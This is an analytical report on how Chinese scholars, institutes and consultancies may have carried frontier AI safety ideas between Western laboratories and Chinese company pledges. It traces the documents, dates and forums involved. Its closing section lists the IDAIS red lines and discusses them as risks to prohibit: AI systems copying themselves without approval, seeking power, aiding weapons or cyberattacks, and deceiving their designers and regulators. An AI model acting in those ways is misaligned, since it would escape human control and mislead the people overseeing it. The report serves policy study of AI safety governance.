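# Chinese expert intermediaries and the movement of frontier AI safety ideas between China and Western laboratories

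## The intermediaries, the ideas they carry and the Chinese documents at issue

A small group of Chinese scholars, research institutes and consultants works on the safety of advanced AI and has standing in both China and the West. These intermediaries meet Western researchers, sign joint statements with them, help write papers and frameworks, and carry ideas between the two sides. Most of the ideas concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Chinese AI companies have also made safety promises, some of which resemble earlier promises by Western companies. Observers disagree about how these ideas reached the Chinese companies.

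The disagreement centres on the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), or AIIA Commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. Seven months earlier, sixteen companies had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), or Seoul Commitments. Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up now also called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen. Both groups promised to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find failures) and to disclose what the models can and cannot do.

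In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, compared the two texts. He found similar promises and "sometimes identical language", and saw good reason to think that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. How the ideas reached the Chinese text remains unclear. Singer also reports that the organisers of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies directly before the summit, and that the AI Industry Alliance had already produced an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, doubted in 2025 that the two sides had converged much. He thinks the signatories probably understood their pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first.

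### Who the intermediaries are

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, is the only private organization among the main intermediary organizations. It publishes an English-language newsletter about Chinese policy and research. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that the British government commissioned from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

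Tsinghua University in Beijing is the academic centre of the group. Three of its institutes matter most: the Institute for AI International Governance under Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet; the Center for International Security and Strategy under Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences under Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. Chinese universities have ties to the state. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that professors often serve as the main conduits for policy ideas. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writes that technology executives dominate AI policy debate in the United States, while in China academics tend to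 fill the government's advisory bodies. This access to government is a large part of why the intermediaries are a plausible channel for AI safety ideas.

Three more bodies have state backing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory are government-backed research institutes. BAAI runs a yearly conference where Chinese and foreign scientists discuss safety, and Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models and publishes a good deal of technical safety research. The third body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), leads the AI Industry Alliance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024), describes CAICT as a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, calls it a "non-state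 public institution" under the same ministry. By either description, CAICT is closer to government than the others, and it is better understood as a possible alternative explanation for the pledges than as a go-between.

Two groupings connect these bodies. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023, bring Chinese and Western scientists together for Track 2 dialogue (talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments). The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Yao convenes IDAIS, leads his Tsinghua institute and helped to build CnAISDA, whose website also features Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT. The same people often appear in more than one body, which can make it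 hard to credit an idea to one body rather than another.

### Red lines, thresholds and safety frameworks

Frontier risks are severe harms from frontier AI. The main ones are AI help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A red line is a capability, behaviour or outcome that someone has declared unacceptable. For instance, scientists at an IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five, including AI systems copying themselves without human approval. A yellow line is an early-warning threshold below a red line, and crossing it calls for stronger safeguards.

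Thresholds are more demanding than red lines, which anyone can declare without saying how to detect a breach. The Seoul signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached" and promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks a developer tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and how it acts.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that would let a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, and tests each new model before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, and then judges how much risk remains. It goes ahead only if the remaining risk falls below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, a company that has signed the Seoul Commitments has promised not to develop or deploy the model at all, a step that distinguishes a safety framework from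 a general promise to test.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies or tests the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by February 2025 ten jurisdictions had one. The British institute tests models and started with a yearly budget of £50 million, while some later institutes deal mainly with privacy, bias or harmful content, according to Singer and his co-authors.

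### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". Sheehan points out that 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) can refer to the extreme risks that English speakers discuss as "AI safety", to a model's cybersecurity, or to "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of its answers. Some analysts therefore translate the word as "safety/security" when the context doesn't make the meaning clear.

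In 2024, TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, used the term *anquan* ("safety" or "security") for different sets of risks in two documents. In February it published a technical document on testing generative AI, most of which concerns content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. In September it published an AI Safety Governance Framework that covers biological and cyber misuse and loss of control.

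Official translations are of limited help. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Communist Party sets its economic and social programme, called for oversight systems for AI *anquan*. The official English version used "safety", whereas translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security", as Concordia AI observes. Sheehan is confident that the Party did not mean censorship in this clause, because it follows passages on food and drug safety and biosecurity, and a separate section deals with AI-generated content. He is much less sure which risks the Party did mean, since an official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and international relations but not loss of control.

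Colville reads the AIIA Commitments in light of this ambiguity. In March 2025 China's internet regulator released standards that require developers to test models against at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, with violations of core socialist values listed first. Ten of the Commitments' seventeen signatories contributed to the standards, which were being prepared by February 2024. Colville infers that "red-teaming" and "safety" mean the same thing in the Commitments as in the standards.

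His evidence is good on what companies must do to get a model approved but weaker on the pledge itself, which came from the industry ministry's side of government rather than from the internet regulator. The signatories also promised research on "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and embodied AI, which is hard to read as censorship. They probably meant different things by the word, and so could all sign. For the same reason, a shared term in a Chinese and a Western text is poor evidence that the writers share a concern, and much weaker evidence than a named risk with a test attached.

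### The documents and their order in time

Three sets of Chinese texts have a disputed or mixed origin. The first is the AIIA Commitments of December 2024 and their expanded version of July 2025. The expanded version added promises on international cooperation and frontier risks, as Wang Miao (汪淼, 2025) reported for the news site IT Home in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*. CAICT led its launch at an event that CnAISDA hosted. The second is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory published in partnership with Concordia AI in July 2025. The third is what individual companies publish about their own models. These company texts can be compared with each successive version of TC260's framework, because a text that follows TC260 more closely than any foreign text suggests that the state is the source.

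The dates below come mostly from Sheehan, Concordia AI, and Singer and his co-authors.

- 2019–2020: Fu Ying leads work on a set of AI principles, including that AI should be safe/secure and controllable. Working groups of the AI Industry Alliance, under CAICT officials, draw up an industry self-discipline pledge.
- September 2021: An expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology, with Xue Lan in the chair, calls for AI to remain always under human control.
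- May and June 2023: Chinese scientists and executives sign a one-sentence international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. BAAI holds a full-day forum on frontier AI safety.
- October and November 2023: IDAIS meets for the first time. Xi Jinping presents China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and China signs the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit.
- March 2024: IDAIS participants agree on red lines in Beijing.
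- May 2024: Zhipu AI signs the Seoul Commitments.
- July 2024: The Third Plenum calls for AI safety oversight.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes the first version of its framework.
- December 2024: Seventeen companies sign the AIIA Commitments.
- February 2025: Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, join the Seoul Commitments, as MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported. CnAISDA launches in Paris.
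- July 2025: The Shanghai framework and the expanded industry pledge appear.
- September 2025: TC260 issues version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.
- February 2026: Shanghai AI Laboratory updates its technical report on frontier risks.
- July and August 2026: Concordia AI launches a second version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks. Z.ai publicly cites safety as a reason for delaying the open release of its GLM-5.3 model.
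- September 2026: TC260's framework reaches version 3.0, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

### Five signs that an intermediary carried an idea

Shared authorship is the most direct sign that an intermediary took part in a document. Concordia AI is a named author of the Shanghai framework, so its participation is clear, but authorship doesn't show who supplied which idea or whether the laboratory would have written much the same text alone. Long author lists make this harder to determine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) has 29 authors, most of them based in the West, including Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI. His inclusion shows a working relationship but almost nothing about the content he contributed. Shared authorship also doesn't automatically carry over from one document to the next. The laboratory's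 updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gives only the laboratory as an affiliation in its author list.

A citation shows that the writers knew a source, but not who introduced them to it. They could have found the Seoul Commitments themselves, since the text has been on a public British government website since May 2024. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance from the same month as the AIIA Commitments, acknowledges that the writers drew on international initiatives, the efforts of various economies and industry practice. CAICT's staff were therefore reading foreign material at the right time, but they could have done so without an intermediary. A missing citation proves even less. Singer argues that a policy idea in China needs traceable Chinese roots to keep its legitimacy, which gives drafters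 a reason to leave foreign sources out.

Similar wording can show that one text derives from another if the shared phrases are distinctive enough. Promises to red-team models or publish their limitations are common in the industry, so two drafters might have taken them from a third document. The selection and order of promises are better evidence than any single phrase. Even a perfect match would identify only the source, not who passed it on to the drafters.

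Dates are most useful for ruling out explanations. IDAIS's work from October 2023 onwards cannot explain the 2021 call for human control, and the alliance's first pledge came before Seoul, so CAICT did not learn the form of an industry pledge there. But an early date does not always mean an independent origin. China presented its Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Singer sees as part of a pattern in which Beijing launches a domestic version just before joining an international one.

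That leaves documented contact, meaning records that people met, sat on the same panel or signed the same statement. Such records show only that an idea could have travelled by a given route. For example, Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the IDAIS statement on red lines in March 2024, and two months later the company signed the Seoul Commitments. The scientists may have persuaded him, but the sequence fits equally well with the organisers' direct approach to Chinese companies, or with a start-up that wanted foreign customers and used both occasions to gain visibility.

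The signs are stronger evidence in combination, especially where authorship and distinctive wording coincide. Even together, they do not show whether a company would have done the same thing without the intermediary. Showing that requires evidence from the drafting process, such as interviews or earlier drafts, and little of it is public.

### Mentioned, promised, acted on

How far an idea has been taken up is separate from how it arrived. The lowest degree of uptake is a mention. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, the chief executive of Baichuan, a Chinese start-up, compared the potential of human-level AI to cause human extinction with that of nuclear bombs, but this committed his company to nothing. The next degree is a company's promise, such as the Seoul Commitments or the AIIA Commitments of December 2024. Outsiders can hold a company to the text of its promise, although the AIIA Commitments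 set no deadlines. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025), Elmgren, Singer and Guest judged that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

The third degree is action, when a company tests for a risk, adds a safeguard or holds something back because of it. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest candidate so far. The company delayed the open release of the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and modify it, and said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia AI researcher said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Concordia AI has a stake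 in that judgement, and the account of the safeguards comes from Z.ai itself.

Action on *anquan* in the other sense is far easier to find. Under rules from 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators must register them with the government, and the regulator tests each model before release. Concordia AI counted 238 registrations in 2024. The tests cover content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, so a Chinese company can truthfully report extensive *anquan* testing without having tested for any frontier risk.

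## The Beijing Academy of AI and Tsinghua University as hosts and advisers

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) brings Chinese and Western researchers together, often in front of a large audience. Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University attend smaller international meetings and also have standing with the Chinese government. An idea from a foreign laboratory could be presented at a BAAI event and then reach an official Chinese text through a Tsinghua adviser. Comparing the dates and wording of the documents shows how often that happened.

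### The Academy and its 2019 principles

The Academy opened in November 2018 with support from the Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) lists Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi among its founders. IAPS calls the Academy government-backed, while the Academy has called itself a "private non-profit scientific research institution", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Both descriptions may be accurate, since IAPS is referring to the Academy's backing and the Academy is referring to its own legal form.

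The Academy also builds models. At its 2023 conference it released Aquila, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, and FlagEval, a testing platform with 84,433 questions. According to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), FlagEval scored models on accuracy, efficiency and robustness, so it mainly measured quality and did not test for frontier risks.

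In May 2019 the Academy published the *Beijing AI Principles* together with Tsinghua, Peking University and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The principles are voluntary and mostly general, but one encourages continuing research on the potential risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and of superintelligence. The Academy held its first full-day safety forum four years later. English-language writers had already been discussing superintelligence under that name for years, so the principles' early date doesn't show that the concern originated in China.

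### The safety forum of June 2023

The Academy has held a conference every year since 2019. A deputy mayor of Beijing and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening of the June 2023 conference, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*. The next day, 10 June, was devoted to a forum on AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated the forum.

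Three Western laboratories sent speakers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the forum by video and took questions. Longport's preview of the programme lists Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* mentions an unnamed speaker from DeepMind, and IAPS names Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, among the foreigners who spoke at the Academy's safety forums in 2023 and 2024. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, held a public conversation with Yao. Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google, gave the closing talk. The programme also included the launch of the Chinese edition of Brian Christian's book on alignment.

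Altman proposed an inclusive process for drawing up international norms, and cooperation that would let countries verify that others were developing powerful systems safely. He described OpenAI's interest in scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. He also asked for help, saying that China had "some of the best AI talent in the world" and that alignment needed it, as Global Times (2023) reported. Hinton said that superintelligence might arrive sooner than he used to think, and that he knew of no case of a much less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Russell was most worried about unconstrained competition between technology companies, according to Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023).

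Chinese speakers also took part in the debate. Huang Tiejun, the Academy's dean, argued that people know so little about how to build safe AI that nobody can close the discussion. Western opinion was divided too, so a Chinese company executive who attended could have come away persuaded by either side. Yann LeCun of Meta, for example, told the conference that human-level AI was nowhere near and that designers could control future systems through the goals they set.

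Several people whom the forum might be credited with persuading had already taken a position. Knight (2023) reported in *Chinese and US Scientists Are Equally Unsettled by AI* that the Academy's director had signed the March open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models. The director's signature therefore cannot be a result of the forum, although the Academy's promise of more alignment work, which Knight also reported, might be. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, warned about losing control of advanced AI in a speech on 26 May, two weeks before the forum. Concordia AI believed he was the first head of a major Chinese technology company to do so in public.

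Chinese researchers had also begun technical work. In May 2023 a group at Peking University began releasing software for a safer form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The group applied it to Meta's LLaMA model. It had evidently taken up a Western method and model without needing anyone to introduce them in Beijing.

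The forum also came too early to pass on the main idea in the later company pledges, since Western companies only began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023. Our best guess is that the forum helped people get to know each other and gave the subject some respectability, because a vice minister had opened the conference.

Wu Zhaohui's later role shows how hard it is to trace an official's statements back to a conference. In November 2023 he represented China at Britain's AI Safety Summit, where he called for AI to remain under human control. He had attended a conference where Hinton and Russell spoke on that subject. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* reports that he referred to Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative, which had used nearly the same phrase a few weeks earlier, and a vice minister abroad would be expected to repeat it.

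### The June 2024 panel

A year later the Academy's conference again included a panel of Chinese and Western speakers on AI safety. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, mentioned national safety institutes. Several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for the idea of a Chinese one. Singer and colleagues write that before this panel there had been no immediate sign that China might set one up.

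This is the closest the Academy has come to a foreign suggestion with a visible Chinese reply, but it does not show that Tegmark gave the panellists the idea. The British and American institutes were seven months old by then, and the panellists may have wanted a Chinese counterpart for some time and used the occasion to say so. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who advises the government, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in the same month. Sheehan reported rumours throughout 2024 that prominent people were lobbying for an institute, while several parts of the state competed to lead on AI governance. The panel's enthusiasm could not settle that competition, and CnAISDA, based at Tsinghua, did not launch until eight months later.

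### The US Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to organisations that the US government considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) states that the Academy was listed for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation. It also states that the Academy had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes, but the Bureau published no evidence with the rule. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports the Academy's reply that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety.

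The listing requires anyone sending the Academy an item covered by US export rules, including certain products made outside the United States, to get a licence, which officials refuse by default. The committee of government departments that runs the list can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

Elmgren and colleagues point out that the list does not cover non-commercial interaction, so an American researcher may still sign a joint statement with the Academy's scientists or talk to them at a conference. They add that the boundary is unclear for technical subjects such as AI, and that a listing is bound to discourage people from such contact. A cautious university lawyer, for example, may well advise against a trip that the rule allows.

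Testing methods are probably the hardest case. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan said that learning how to test a model for a dangerous capability can indirectly help someone build that capability. He still saw room to share fairly high-level information about testing. Western laboratories might most want their Chinese counterparts to have this kind of safety work, but it is also the kind most likely to worry export lawyers.

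Some exchange has continued through other bodies. The Academy belongs to CnAISDA, which held well-attended panels with foreign experts in Shanghai in July 2025 on topics including technical verification and the risks of AI agents. Elmgren and colleagues think many in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time. Other governments also have more freedom to cooperate than the American one. Singapore has worked with the Academy on red-teaming, and Singer and colleagues suggest that such partners could shape what CnAISDA works on. The Academy's own conference is probably less useful to American laboratories than it was in 2023, when three of them sent speakers.

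### Xue Lan

Xue Lan trained in engineering and public policy. He runs his Tsinghua institute and is also dean of Schwarzman College, whose master's students come mostly from outside China. His formal title as a cabinet adviser is Counselor of the State Council, according to Climateer Investing (2024).

His institute lets him bring foreigners into Chinese policy discussions. It makes recommendations on Chinese regulation, studies other countries' rules and takes part in Track 2 dialogues. In December 2023 Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held a forum on AI governance, where Concordia AI chaired a session on frontier AI safety. In July 2024 the institute ran a forum on governing frontier AI at Shanghai's World AI Conference, and Yao took part, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on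 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024).

Xue's main international text is "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which he wrote with Yao, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. It first appeared in October 2023 and was published in *Science* in May 2024. The paper warns of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems and calls on major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue has also signed IDAIS statements.

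In July 2024 several Chinese institutions jointly published "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", with Xue as lead drafter. It shares the concern with severe risks found in his international work, but its proposals differ. As Sheehan describes it, the report asks governments to treat risk-assessment tools and libraries of safety resources as public goods, fund them, and spread them through international networks. Sheehan does not mention a spending target for companies.

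Two months later IDAIS met in Venice, and its participants called AI safety a "global public good", according to the Institute for AI Industry Research's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024). The Chinese domestic text came before this joint statement with Western scientists, so the phrase may have spread from China. "Public good" is a common term in international policy, so it is weaker evidence than a more unusual phrase would be, but it is one of the few signs of ideas moving in that direction.

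### Fu Ying

The Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads has long held dialogues with American think tanks on AI and national security. The best known is a Track 2 dialogue with the Brookings Institution, which Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl discussed in an April 2024 Brookings article, "Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue".

A national security dialogue like this one could plausibly influence how Chinese diplomats talk about AI, and whether the two governments talk at all, but it would be a surprising source for a company's promise to set risk thresholds for its own models. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave American officials "the cold shoulder" when they raised AI safety. The Track 2 talks had not made Chinese officials eager to discuss it by then, whatever else they had achieved.

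In 2024, five years after she led work on AI principles in China, Fu began to sign statements with Western scientists. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists her as a signatory for the meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In February 2025, after signing two of these statements, she presented CnAISDA in Paris and in an English-language article for the *South China Morning Post*. In the article, she wrote that the great AI powers should cooperate on severe risks despite their rivalry.

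In the same article, Fu disagrees with Bengio, one of her co-signatories, who has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She replied that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Her position also suits Chinese industry, since many of China's leading models are open-weight. She had signed statements with Bengio about catastrophic risk without accepting his view of what should follow for Chinese companies. Signing a joint statement is therefore a poor guide to which foreign proposals a person will support at home.

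### Andrew Yao

Yao was born in China and spent thirty years at American universities before returning in 2004 to become a dean at Tsinghua. His institute there houses the "Yao Class", a small undergraduate programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Z.ai also came out of Tsinghua. Yao more recently became head of the university's College of AI. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter praising his scientific work.

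According to Sheehan, he began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently in 2023. That June, he and Russell discussed how AI could reflect everyone's interests and how countries might cooperate before an arms race began. In October he co-wrote the paper on extreme risks and convened the first IDAIS meeting with Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, as *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) records. He was also a senior adviser to the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio led.

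He has been at least as blunt in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory argued there that research should urgently shift towards safety. Gao Wen, another senior scientist with government posts, told the same conference that artificial general intelligence was a distant possibility.

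Yao comes closest to being an intermediary who says the same thing in China and in the West, but it is hard to tell which ideas he carried between them. His public concern began about three years before IDAIS existed, so the dialogues cannot have been its source, though they may have made it more urgent. He had spent three decades in American computer science and did not need a conference to learn about the field's worries. He could add his own reputation in China, but there is no public record of an official text that he drafted or changed.

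### Human control before the dialogues

Two Chinese texts that predate the dialogues complicate the claim that Chinese ideas about AI safety came from outside. Fu's 2019 principles state that AI should be safe (or secure) and controllable. In the 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, Xue's ministry committee called for human control.

Fu's principles are the weaker evidence because the word "controllable" is ambiguous. Party leaders have said for years that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. A system can be controllable in that sense if its chips and software are Chinese and the state can regulate them. It is not clear from the word alone whether Fu meant this or operators' control of a machine.

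The 2021 text is much closer to what Western safety researchers mean. It also left a trail in official language:

- July 2023: Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, tells the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".
- October 2023: Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative includes a call to ensure that AI always remains under human control.
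- November 2023: Wu Zhaohui repeats the demand at the British summit.
- January 2024: Premier Li Qiang tells the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI is a red line, as Concordia AI reports.

Sheehan reads Xi's initiative as an echo of the 2021 norms, one ministry's non-binding guidance, which the initiative raised to a principle endorsed by the leadership. This evidence suggests that the demand for human control reached Xi through a Chinese advisory committee.

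The reuse of the 2021 wording does not rule out foreign influence, for two reasons. First, Chinese scientists were already using foreign arguments in 2021. That year Gao Wen co-wrote a paper on what would happen if an AI system could repeatedly improve itself, and concluded that without countermeasures the default result would "inevitably be catastrophic". Sheehan notes that similar claims were already common in the global research community. Ideas that scientists had read in English could have entered a Chinese committee well before anyone held a dialogue. Second, the leadership had reason to prefer a Chinese phrase even if foreign events prompted it to speak, so the reuse is better evidence of where the phrase came from than of why it came back.

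Researchers disagree about what brought it back. After the 2021 norms appeared, Chinese regulators spent the next two years on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and politically sensitive content, and extreme risks stayed at the margins. Singer and colleagues give considerable weight to the international statements and the British summit, which they say made AI safety legitimate as a possible policy priority. Sheehan attributes the change first to ChatGPT, released in late 2022. In the 2026 interview he again described it as largely a response to the technology, and then to groups within China that raised the issue and got some traction with leaders. Since ChatGPT also led to the summit and the dialogues, the two explanations are hard to separate. We think officials would probably have paid more attention to AI risks in 2023 even without the intermediaries, though perhaps not to loss of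 control in particular.

The evidence that ideas came from abroad is stronger for institutions and procedures than for the principle of human control. The 2021 committee said that people must stay in control but set no test for whether they were. Government institutes that examine models, and thresholds at which developers must act, appeared abroad first and entered Chinese discussion later, at events such as the June 2024 panel. China adopted even these only in part. When Sheehan asked people involved in the September 2025 version of TC260's framework what its safety passages meant for policy, they said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

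## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the 2024 red lines

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) sign a joint statement at each meeting, so anyone can see which ideas Chinese and Western scientists endorsed together, and when. How they reached agreement is harder to follow, because the organisers publish only short summaries of the discussions.

### How a meeting produces a statement

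Professors Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first dialogue. Zhang, a former president of Baidu, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, developed the dialogue with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later founded the Safe AI Forum to run the series. Heide had studied Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies and elsewhere, according to his profile on FAR.AI's website. The forum began as a FAR.AI project in 2023. By May 2025 it was an independent American non-profit with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

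The organisation that runs the dialogues is therefore Western, with Chinese institutions as co-hosts. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Good Ventures' *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) records a $1.8 million grant from Open Philanthropy, an American funder, to FAR.AI in April 2024, when the forum was still part of FAR.AI. The grant was for events and outreach, but its description doesn't mention the dialogues.

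Heide also helped to write a guide to running such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). It drew on the literature on Track 2 diplomacy and on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control from 1957. It advised organisers to invite mainly technical people who would engage constructively, to add some from third countries so that the meeting looked less like a contest between the United States and China, and to keep secret who had said what. The IDAIS guest lists largely fit this advice. The signatories in Beijing, for example, included the head of Singapore's AI safety institute.

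In Beijing, the participants agreed on the statement by the end of the first day and presented it to officials and executives on the second. In Venice, they spent the first half of the meeting on the text before policymakers joined them. The organisers do not name a drafter, but someone probably arrived with a draft, since a group of 25 could hardly write five precise prohibitions and a programme for enforcing them in a day.

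The guide gives some idea of where such a draft might come from. It suggested that organisers bring specific proposals and let participants reshape them. Its examples, all taken from well-known papers on AI governance, were licences for the most advanced training runs, safety tests before release and the tracking of large computing clusters. Five months later the Beijing signatories asked for registration of large training runs, which is milder than licensing, and for better tests. The programme for enforcing the red lines probably draws a good deal on Western policy research, though Chinese participants may have changed it.

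### The first meeting, near Oxford

The sources disagree about where the first dialogue was held. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, places it at Bletchley Park. IDAIS and FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* both place it at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 31 October 2023. The organisers are more likely to be right about their own event. Gardels may have confused it with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park the next day.

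The organisers' website lists 20 signatories for this meeting. They agreed that "coordinated global action" on safety research and governance was needed to keep uncontrolled development of frontier AI from posing unacceptable risks. None of them was then running a Chinese AI company, but at least one signatory at the next meeting was.

### The five red lines

The second dialogue took place at the Aman Summer Palace hotel in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Academy as co-host. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets five limits, which the signatories called a non-exhaustive list:

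- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people have both explicitly approved the step and helped with it. The limit covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems with similar or greater abilities.
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the international conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
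- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses" or comparable harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross one of the other four lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do, so a model could cross them without causing harm. The line on power seeking limits what a system does, and the weapons line depends on how much a system adds to what people could do without it. The cyber and deception lines are narrower than their names suggest. A model that finds a software flaw for a human hacker to exploit does not cross the cyber line, and a chatbot that lies to its users about matters unrelated to the red lines does not cross the deception line.

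Several of the conditions are hard to apply. Suppose testers tell a model to copy itself to another server, and it does so without help. The line requires both human approval and human assistance, and the testers gave only approval, so on a literal reading the model has crossed it. A developer could reasonably reply that the model acted only on instruction and that this was what the signatories wanted to protect. "Unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are also open to interpretation, since the statement gives no figures for them. The signatories knew that the lines could not yet be used as tests, and they called for methods to make this possible before any system came close to crossing them.

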